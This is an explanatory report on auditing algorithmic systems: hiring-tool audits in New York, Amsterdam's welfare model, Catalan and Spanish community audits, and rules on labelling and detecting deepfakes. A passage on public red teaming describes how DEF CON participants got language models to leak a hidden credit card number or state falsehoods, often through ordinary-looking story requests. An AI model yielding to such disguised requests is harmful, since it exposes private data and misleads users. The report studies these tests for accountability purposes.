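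In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit. The other 253 did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such a tool or may have decided that theirs fell outside the rules. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

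Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This might be rational, because the fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, and a published low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive lawsuit.

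Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union, collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. Each audit contains many ratios, and in 53 per cent of the audits at least one was below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

The bigger problem is missing data. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 100 applicants in the earlier example had not given their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 36 of 300, or 12 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.4. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 136 of 300 and the ratio about 1.5. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the extreme case is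 unlikely. If the missing applicants resembled the others, 28 per cent of the ratios would be below 0.8.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few records, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit couldn't show how the tool treats people. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data.

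The state comptroller reviewed the city department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also rang the city's helpline to make test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so would gain from stricter enforcement.

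The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why so few people complain or to set up its own process for finding violations. Job applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them, so enforcement that relies on their complaints will miss most violations.

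The department may now become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a new commissioner who has more money, more staff and a research division, and who has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. But he has been at least as interested in pricing and subscriptions, and it is too early to tell how much of the added money and staff will go to work on hiring tools.

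### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam tried to measure and remove bias in Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, before relying on it. The model picked out applications that might contain mistakes and sent them to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

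Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on code and documents that the city handed over as soon as journalists asked for them in January 2023. Similar requests elsewhere had taken more than a year. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. The journalists therefore had to place some trust in the city, which couldn't exactly reproduce a few of its earlier results.

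Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. None was gender or ethnic background, but the designers knew that some of the 15 could act as substitutes for these. The model was trained on past investigations, so it could reproduce the caseworkers' prejudices. More than half of the training cases were marked as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

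The first version illustrates how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply base rates of about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch ones, so Chouldechova's conflict applied. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

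It then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to flag people wrongly if they lacked Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely if they had a non-Western nationality. Caseworkers were also biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men, and people with a foreign nationality slightly less often than Dutch people.

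To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave justified investigations more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the reverse for unjustified suspicions. On the test applications, this removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people widened. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, believed the early results had vindicated the approach, according to the Pulitzer Center.

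From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than investigations under the old process. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

Lighthouse Reports attributes part of this outcome to the conflict between fairness measures and argues that reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another. That goes further than the theorem, which proves only that certain measures can't all be equal at once. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps together. The theorem also can't explain why the bias reversed, since the reversal happened on the single measure that the city had chosen. The correction was probably unreliable because the training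 cases were very different from ordinary applications, and chance may also have affected the results from three months of applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, there were too many investigations because the city had set the cut-off score too low, and the city could have raised it.

### State laws in late 2026

Colorado and California are about to regulate a wider range of automated decisions than New York City does, but with different methods. Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The narrower replacement and a set of California rules are both due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

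*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's law with California's rules. Colorado's law covers organisations of any size that let a tool materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, public benefits and several other matters. They must tell people about the tool and, after an unfavourable decision, explain in plain language what part it played. People can then correct false personal data, but not the score. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, and only when a tool makes the decision without a person who understands its output and has the authority to change the result. These businesses must generally offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human reviewer, though some hiring tools are exempt if they work without unlawful discrimination.

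Colorado was still settling the details of its rules in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least another twelve months on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer groups, including EPIC, wanted stronger rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law, so the start in January may have little immediate effect.

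Other states have passed narrower laws. An Illinois law on AI in employment has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the AI Law Tracker. Mills reports that since October, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in certain layoff notices whether AI was involved.

The Colorado and California rules mainly help individuals, while New York City's law produces statistics about groups. A woman rejected for a job in Denver will be able to find out what part a tool played in the decision, but not whether it rejects most women. In New York, she might be able to find that out from the audit results on the employer's website, if the employer has published them, but they will contain nothing about her own case.

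### What an audit can establish

An audit with good records can establish how large a gap is and whether chance could explain it. Many public bodies do not know this about their own tools. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam could stop a faulty system after three months because it had measured the results.

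However, an impact ratio can't identify the cause of a gap. In the earlier example, the tool selected 60 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women. If the men and women had applied for two different jobs, the gap could be due to different selection rates for those jobs.

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Office job | 45 of 100 (45%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Warehouse job | 15 of 100 (15%) | 27 of 180 (15%) |
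| Both jobs | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |

The tool selected men and women at the same rate for each job, and the ratio of 0.6 arose because most women applied for the job that was harder to get. The employer might still be at fault, for instance if it had shown the office advertisement mostly to men. The auditor would have to examine the advertising to find out, because people who never saw the job don't appear in the hiring records. Pooling can also hide discrimination in one job when the figures for another are good. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62 per cent of the New York audits.

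Audits also miss discrimination against groups that nobody records. New York's law does not require ratios for age, disability or pregnancy. Welfare officials seldom investigate people a tool has not flagged, so in ordinary use they can only estimate how many true cases it misses and whether it misses one group's mistakes more often than another's.

An audit also cannot settle whether a city should use such a tool at all. Lighthouse Reports recounts that Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients, the people Smart Check would screen. The council sharply criticised the project, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

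## Audits and red teaming led by communities

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could criticise Smart Check but not stop it. In a community-led audit, the people a system affects help decide what to examine and how, usually with a non-profit that has the technical skills. These auditors can rarely see the model or the operator's records, so they have to work out from outside what the system does.

Affected people know things that developers and officials can miss. In the invented council, a seasonal worker would know that the letter about a stopped payment arrives after the rent is due. An auditor with a perfect set of scores might never ask about the letter. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum argue in *Community-led AI Audits* that outside experts tend to test only the problems they have thought of. But even experienced campaigners often don't know enough about AI to describe or challenge the harm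 it does, so communities and experts need each other's help.

Gemma Galdon-Clavell founded Eticas, whose non-profit foundation has run many of these audits. Eticas' *2026 Guide to Community-Led AI Audits* describes six of them, drawn from four countries and nearly a decade of work. The methods come from Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023), where "adversarial" means the auditors work without the operator's help.

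### How to audit a system from outside

The auditors and the community group first choose a system and list everyone involved with it. The person who uses a system is often not the person it harms. For example, a personnel officer uses a hiring tool, but an applicant loses the job. The group then checks what information it can legally obtain, agrees on questions and methods, collects and analyses the data, and writes recommendations. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise planning from the start how the community will use the results, such as in a court case.

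| Method | What the auditors do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Send a website or app many automated queries and record the answers | Shows what the system does, but not why |
| Test accounts ("sock puppets") | Invent users who differ in one respect and compare how the system treats them | Invented users may not behave like real ones |
| User experiments | Ask real people to follow a script and record what happens | Usually few participants |
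| Data donation | Ask people to hand over their own records | Volunteers may differ from everyone else |
| Interviews and observation | Ask people how the system affects them and watch them use it | Can't show how common a problem is |
| Comparing outputs | Check predictions against what happened later, or against another system | Outcome data are often old or missing |

Data donation is possible in Europe because data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Many other countries have similar laws. If 300 drivers request their records from an app and pool them, an auditor can look for patterns that no single driver could see. Campaigners can also ask public bodies for documents under freedom-of-information laws.

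Scraping and test accounts carry some legal risk because a company's terms of use may forbid them. Data requests are safer for the auditors but can expose participants, since donated records may reveal someone's health, ethnicity or union membership. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues therefore recommend obtaining written consent, removing names and other identifying details, and limiting who can see the original data.

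### A parole tool in Catalonia

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explains that officials use it for decisions about temporary leave, transfers and parole. The tool estimates five risks: reoffending of any kind, violent reoffending, self-harm, violence in prison and breaking the terms of leave. A short version uses 10 risk factors and the full version 43. Desmarais (2024), in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*, reports that RisCanvi affected about 7,713 people as of 2022.

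Eticas wanted to know whether RisCanvi was reliable and fair, and whether prisoners could challenge it. Its partner Irídia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, found the right people to interview, won their trust and conducted the interviews. The interviewees included prisoners, prison staff, lawyers, psychologists and one of the officials who validate RisCanvi's results. Eticas also compared the tool's risk factors with data on 3,600 people released in 2015.

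The interviews produced the most convincing findings. Prisoners had the most at stake but knew the least about the tool. Prison staff didn't know how it worked and didn't feel able to contradict it. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports that staff changed the tool's result in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and an official gave AlgorithmWatch a similar figure. The interviews suggest that staff usually defer to the tool, although such close agreement could also mean that it is very good.

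The statistical part of the audit is weaker because it relies on data from 2015, which Eticas says were the only public set available. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist who led RisCanvi's design, told Desmarais that the tool had changed substantially since then. Eticas could not test the current version on current prisoners.

The Catalan Justice Department had meanwhile commissioned its own audit from a data company with access to internal records. Dribia Data Research's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024) reports an *AUC* score for each outcome the tool predicts. For reoffending, this is the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The full version of RisCanvi scored 0.65 for reoffending of any kind and 0.68 for violent reoffending, close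 to the 0.7 that Dribia cites for the American tool COMPAS.

These scores are better than chance, but the tool misses most reoffenders. The full version rated only 19 per cent of them as high risk, along with 6 per cent of the people who did not reoffend. Dribia puts the rate of the events RisCanvi is meant to predict at around 5 per cent. At that rate, 50 of every 1,000 prisoners would reoffend. The tool would rate about 9 of them as high risk, along with about 61 of the other 950, so roughly seven in eight high-risk ratings would be wrong. That share would be smaller if the reoffending rate were higher.

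Dribia's results therefore support some of Eticas' doubts about reliability, but give less support to its verdict on fairness. Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version. The short version, however, underestimated the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30, and made more mistakes about whether foreigners would reoffend.

With access to the software, Dribia found problems that prisoners could not have known about: the program had no documentation, and any change to it depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. But Dribia's error analysis covered only the tool's ratings, not what staff did with them, which the interviews had explored. Tests of the ratings also leave out people who have none. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports on research, co-written by Andrés Pueyo, into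 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022. About 79 per cent had no valid assessment at the time.

In February 2025 the Justice Department told Ara that it was recalibrating RisCanvi and hoped to have the new version working that year. It defended the tool by citing the audit it had commissioned from Dribia, and claimed a success rate of 75 to 80 per cent. Dribia's scores for the full version fall in that range for self-harm and violence in prison, but not for reoffending. Dribia had recommended at least reviewing the cut-offs, so its audit is a more likely reason for the update than Eticas' work.

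### Ride-hailing in Madrid and Andalusia

Eticas examined Uber, Cabify and Bolt in Spain together with Taxi Project 2.0, which campaigns for the taxi trade, and Observatorio TAS, which defends platform workers. Eticas' *Adversarial audit of ride-hailing platforms* (2023) investigates whether the three apps' prices move together, whether the companies respect drivers' rights, and whether passengers in poor neighbourhoods pay more.

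To study prices, the auditors sent automated trip requests for 15 routes every ten minutes for three months, or about 13,000 requests per route for each app. They measured the correlation between the apps' prices, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between Uber's and Cabify's prices was 0.40 to 0.46 on all seven routes in Andalusia. Between Uber's and Bolt's, it was 0.56 to 0.66 on five of the eight routes in Madrid. Eticas concluded that the algorithms appeared to be colluding.

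This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. All three apps raise prices when more people want cars than there are drivers, so if a storm sends thousands of people looking for a ride, all three will charge more even if the companies ignore each other's prices. The auditors could have compared prices under similar demand, or checked whether one app's price changes regularly followed another's. The taxi trade competes with these apps and would gain from a finding against them, which is another reason for a stricter test.

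The study of poor neighbourhoods shows how hard it can be to get enough data. Eticas asked Uber passengers in Madrid to request their trip records from the company and donate them. The records took several days to arrive, and too few passengers took part. The auditors instead collected fares for 20 short routes in ten neighbourhoods of Madrid and Málaga. Prices per kilometre tended to be lower in richer areas, with correlations of −0.11 for Uber, −0.27 for Bolt and −0.37 for Cabify.

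Eticas calls all three results statistically significant, but the published correlations don't support that. With 20 routes, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as Cabify's about one time in nine, and one at least as strong as Uber's about two times in three. Cabify's result also depends heavily on one poor neighbourhood in Málaga, where both routes cost €12.48. Cabify's other 18 fares were between €4.50 and €5.80. The small-sample objection is right here, although Eticas described this part of the audit as exploratory.

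The auditors learned more from drivers and a fleet manager. Since 2021, Spanish law has given workers the right to know the rules of algorithms that affect their working conditions, but drivers said that an app could lock them out for cancelling too many trips, without defining the limit. Screenshots from Cabify's software for fleet managers showed an internal score for each driver, separate from the rating that passengers see. Drivers with similar hours and earnings had different scores, with no explanation. The software also listed the tip for each ride, while drivers' payslips combined wages, bonuses and tips in one figure. A few interviews can't establish how many drivers lose money this way, but the screenshots are good evidence that the companies recorded information the drivers didn't get.

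*Collusion and discriminatory practices by urban transportation platforms* (Vink, 2023) explains that Taxi Project had planned a legal complaint from the start. In May 2024, Taxi Project complained to Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, citing the audit as evidence. The CNMC closed the case in March 2025 without opening formal proceedings. Its *Acuerdo de no incoación y archivo de las actuaciones* (2025) finds no sign of an infringement, partly because similar behaviour does not prove coordination if there is another reasonable explanation. The regulator also noted that the three companies calculate prices differently.

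The regulator answered the audit's main claim well with its reasoning about other explanations, but it discussed the price data less thoroughly. It relied on eight trips submitted by another complainant, for which the apps had quoted different prices. It did not discuss the audit's correlations, even though prices that differ at any one moment can still rise and fall together. The complainants had collected far more data than the regulator discussed, but only the regulator could demand information from the companies.

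### Reaching people whom official data miss

Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023) examines how commercial face-analysis systems treat people with Down syndrome. Zurich Insurance's Spanish business created one of these systems, Azul, which estimates a customer's age, body mass index and smoking habits from a webcam image and then suggests a price for life insurance. Cedown Jerez, an organisation that has long supported people with Down syndrome, recruited participants who trusted it enough to donate their data.

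Eticas' *The Impact of Facial Recognition on People with Disabilities* reports that the inaccuracy of age predictions was 7.19 per cent for participants with Down syndrome and 4.45 per cent for others. Some predictions were wrong by as much as 21 years. People recruited through one organisation may not represent everyone with Down syndrome, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a self-selected group can still show that a failure happens, and a developer could use those cases to start fixing it. An auditor would also have to compare insurance quotes to establish unfair pricing, because a customer whose age the system underestimates might pay less.

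In another project, Eticas needed its partner's knowledge to find the places to test. Ride-hailing apps set prices and send cars partly according to past demand in each small area, so people in isolated Roma settlements might pay more or get worse service. Many of these settlements are informal, and official records don't show where they are. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a Spanish organisation that has worked with Roma communities for years, shared its own data on the settlements' locations. Eticas was still working on the audit in January 2025.

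Judging by the earlier ride-hailing audit, this one would need many more than 20 routes to be convincing, each repeated at different times, and comparison neighbourhoods equally far from the city centre. Otherwise, distance alone might explain a higher price. The settlement data also need careful protection, since someone hostile to Roma people could use them too.

Eticas worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of domestic violence survivors, to audit VioGén, software that Spanish police use to estimate whether an attacker will strike again. In a testimonial on Eticas' *Community-led AI Audits* page, the foundation says the work contributed to an updated system, VioGén 2, and helped save lives. The audit may well have helped, but a partner's testimonial can't show how much. The press also put pressure on VioGén. Desmarais recounts that a New York Times investigation found the software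 had rated a woman as low risk before her husband murdered her.

### Public red teaming and bias bounties

These audits examine systems in use in prisons, cars and insurance offices. In public red teaming, organisers instead invite many people to try to make a model fail, often in a single session. Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, has organised several of these exercises and partnered with the Singapore government in its 2024 challenge on cultural stereotypes.

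A well-known red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. More than 2,200 people tested eight language models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each person had 50 minutes and a list of challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or state a political falsehood. Participants did not know whose model they were testing. Many of the successful attempts looked like ordinary requests, such as asking a model to write a story.

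People who attend a hacker convention are not a representative sample of the public, though the organisers also brought in community college students. This bias matters less than it would in a survey, because one reproducible failure is useful whoever finds it. But even a larger crowd of similar people would still miss some failures if none of them spoke Yoruba or used a screen reader. As in Singapore's challenge, the number of failures found is a poor measure of safety.

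The companies supplied the models and could benefit from thousands of hours of mostly unpaid work. In return, participants got to test models without breaking the terms of use, and the public learned something about how the models fail. Whether that is a fair exchange depends largely on what the companies do with the results. The White House, which supported the event, expected the companies to fix the problems participants found, but nothing obliged them to. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a problem has been fixed, because a model that refuses one prompt may still respond to a reworded version.

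Red-teaming results can go unpublished even when a government agency is a partner. In October 2024, Humane Intelligence and the American standards agency NIST ran a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia. Wired reported in August 2025 that participants had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, but that NIST never published its report. People Wired interviewed said the agency feared a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. As a result, the public could not learn from the report or ask the developers what they had fixed.

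Some organisers run *bias bounties*, in which people compete for prizes by showing how a system treats groups unfairly. Twitter held an early one in 2021 for the algorithm that cropped photographs for previews. Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student, won the top prize of $3,500. He altered computer-generated faces in small steps and found that the algorithm favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter had already begun to abandon automatic cropping after its own researchers found bias, so the bounty added evidence but did not prompt the main fix. Rumman Chowdhury, whose team ran the competition, later co-founded Humane Intelligence, which has also held bias bounties.

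Bounties only partly address the objection about unpaid labour. If 50 people each spend a week on a bounty and three win prizes, the other 47 go unpaid. A flat fee for everyone who takes part would be fairer, and it would attract people who can't afford to risk a week without pay. It would also cost more, and the organisers would need to check that participants had made a real effort.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, argues that the public should do more than attack finished products, and that affected people should also help decide which harms matter and whether a system should exist at all. This would address a limitation of the DEF CON format, where the organisers wrote the challenges in advance. A participant who extracts a credit card number from a chatbot has no chance to object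 that the chatbot shouldn't have had the number.

In 2026, work with faith leaders applied red teaming to the spiritual guidance that chatbots give, a subject few AI developers know well. If a Muslim with diabetes asks a chatbot about fasting during Ramadan, a doctor could catch dangerous medical advice, and an imam would notice if the answer left out Islamic law's exemption for people who are ill. Religious authorities disagree on many questions, even within one faith, so such a test needs graders from several traditions. It should also record their disagreements, because an average score might hide an answer that one community considers seriously wrong.

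### Who pays and who has to act

The people affected by AI systems seldom have much money for audits, and foundations and individual donors fund a good part of this work in Europe. The European AI & Society Fund's *How the AI accountability Community of Practice helps collectively shape the direction* describes a network in which about 20 of the fund's grantees share experience of data requests, investigations, reports of harm and court cases. Donors can influence which systems a group examines, and a project may end when its grant does. Still, an auditor paid by a donor is in a better position to publish bad findings than one paid by the company being tested, as New York's unpublished hiring audits suggest.

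The most serious weakness is that nobody has to act on the findings. The Catalan government relied on the audit it had commissioned, and the Spanish competition regulator closed its case without discussing the price correlations. Better evidence might have made the price audit harder to dismiss, but it would not have given Taxi Project the power to inspect an algorithm or change a price.

A law that already protects the people affected can provide that power. The ride-hailing audit cites a case in Bologna, where a labour court examined the algorithm that the delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its couriers. Couriers who missed shifts, for whatever reason, got fewer opportunities to work. The court ruled that this discriminated against those who had been ill, cared for a child or gone on strike. The couriers did not need to prove how the whole algorithm worked, because the law already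 protected those absences and the court could enforce it.

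## Programmes against misinformation, deepfakes and scams

Unlike the couriers in Bologna, who knew which company to sue, people deceived by a fake video usually don't know who made it, and the maker may live in another country. Programmes against AI-made falsehoods therefore try to intervene at several points between the maker and the victim.

In a hypothetical scam, a gang takes a real television interview with a famous Indian industrialist and clones his voice to make him appear to recommend an investment scheme. A retired teacher in Chennai gets the clip from her cousin on WhatsApp and transfers her savings. The company behind the voice-cloning software could have refused the job or marked the file as AI-made. Social media platforms could have detected the clip, then labelled or removed it. A fact-checker could have warned the cousin. Training might have made the teacher suspicious, and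 her bank could have delayed the payment or refunded it. Political misinformation spreads in much the same way, but a bank can't reverse its effects.

### Marking a file when it is made

A visible label marks a picture or recording as AI-made. A *provenance record* is hidden data about how a file was made and edited. The best-known standard, Content Credentials, comes from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google. Software that follows it calculates a short code from the file's contents, then uses a secret key to sign the code and a note of the tool used. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the file, the code no longer matches. A valid record identifies the tool that signed the file, but a signed file can still mislead.

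These records are easy to lose. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and they had to open the description to see this. Watermarks, which hide a pattern in the image or sound, survive copying better, though editing can damage them. The gang could avoid both by using an open-weight voice model that adds no mark. A missing record therefore proves little, especially since most genuine photographs don't have one either.

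### Labelling rules in China, India and the EU

China, India and the European Union all now require labels, but they divide the work differently.

| | China | India | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 2 August 2026; hidden marks from older AI systems since 2 December 2026 |
| Who must act | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | AI services and platforms; users of large platforms must declare AI content | Suppliers of AI systems, and organisations that publish the results |
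| What the rules cover | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Realistic images, audio and video of people or events | Hidden marks on text, images, audio and video; visible labels on deepfakes and some public-interest text |
| Penalty | Left to other laws | Loss of legal protection for users' posts | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out a detailed labelling procedure for platforms. A platform first checks a post for a hidden mark and, if it finds one, labels the post as AI-made. If there is no mark but the user declares that AI made the post, the label warns that the post may be AI-made. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI content.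 The three labels show viewers how strong the evidence is. However, an AI service may supply a file without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the file. The service must keep a record of the transaction for at least six months, but the record would help the police only if the user had given a real name.

India's rules require platforms to block the most harmful AI content, including intimate images made without consent and deceptive impersonation, according to JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a law firm's summary. The fake industrialist would be unlawful even with a label. Other realistic AI content needs a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent hidden data that identifies the tool used to make it. Platforms with more than five million registered users must also ask people whether their uploads are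 AI-made and use technical tools to check the answers. An earlier draft required labels to cover 10 per cent of an image, but the government dropped that requirement. The rules mostly leave out plain text, so a chatbot's false article about a candidate may need no label.

European law requires publishers to label AI-written text on public matters, with a large exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Companies can follow the voluntary code to show that they comply with the law, and 266 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed it by 18 November (European Commission, 2026). Companies whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December to start adding hidden marks, according to Lewis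 Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

On the same day, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. A ban makes more sense than a label here, because telling viewers that an image is fake does little to protect the person in it.

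China has the longest record of enforcement. By February 2026, regulators had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). In April they acted against three apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, for improper labelling, with measures including inquiries, warnings, correction orders and penalties for the individuals responsible (China Daily, 2026). A broader campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items by September, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These figures come from the regulator and measure its activity. Without an estimate of how much unlabelled content remains online, they are poor evidence that the rules work.

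### How people respond to labels

Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Labelling headlines as AI-generated can therefore slightly reduce trust in accurate reporting.

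Labels may be more useful on a video of a real person. If the teacher had known that AI made the industrialist's speech, she would have had good reason to doubt that he gave it. But even a clear warning doesn't remove such a video's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 175 to 275 participants each, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning that the video was fake.

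Labelling some content can also make the rest look more trustworthy. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made readers more likely to think the unmarked false headlines were accurate. If AI labels have the same effect, a labelling law that honest companies follow and criminals ignore could slightly help the criminals.

### Why a detector is not enough

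Since criminals won't label their fakes, platforms and fact-checkers use detectors, which are programs that check a file for signs that AI made or altered it. Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. For example, a platform might check 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both real and fake videos. The detector would catch 95 of the fakes but also flag 495 of the 9,900 real videos, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, would be correct.

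If p is the share of items that are fake and a is the detector's accuracy on both kinds, the share of alarms that are correct is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

| Accuracy on real and fake items | 1% of items are fake | 10% are fake | 50% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16% | 68% | 95% |
| 80% | 4% | 31% | 80% |

A platform that automatically removed everything the first detector flagged would delete about five real videos for every fake one. If a second detector were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 78 per cent of the videos that both flagged would be fake. In practice, detectors trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

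Deepfake detectors are also less accurate outside the laboratory. Apps such as WhatsApp compress videos to save data, which removes some of the fine detail that detectors rely on. In a test by Rössler and colleagues (2019), a leading detector was right about 99 per cent of the time on uncompressed videos of faces but only 81 per cent on heavily compressed ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024, with material from 88 websites in 52 languages. The leading open-source detectors' AUC scores, which measure how well they separate real from fake, were 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

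These files differed from the older test sets in several ways, including newer methods of making fakes, so compression can't explain the whole drop. Language is another likely cause for audio. Marek, Kawa and Syga (2024) found that voice detectors trained on English varied widely in accuracy in other languages, and that even a little training data in the target language helped. In 2025 the human rights organisation WITNESS, which connects journalists with forensic experts, warned that detectors often fail on poor-quality files and in languages their makers have neglected.

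The Indian government has introduced its own detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (IANS, 2026), and its AI safety institute funds several more. Tests on compressed clips in Tamil or Odia would be a better guide to the tools' value than the accuracy their developers measure on clean files.

### An Indian tip line for suspected deepfakes

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit combines detection tools with human judgement. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers and publishers, opened it in March 2024 with support from Meta, the owner of WhatsApp. Anyone can send it a suspicious video or audio clip through WhatsApp, in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu.

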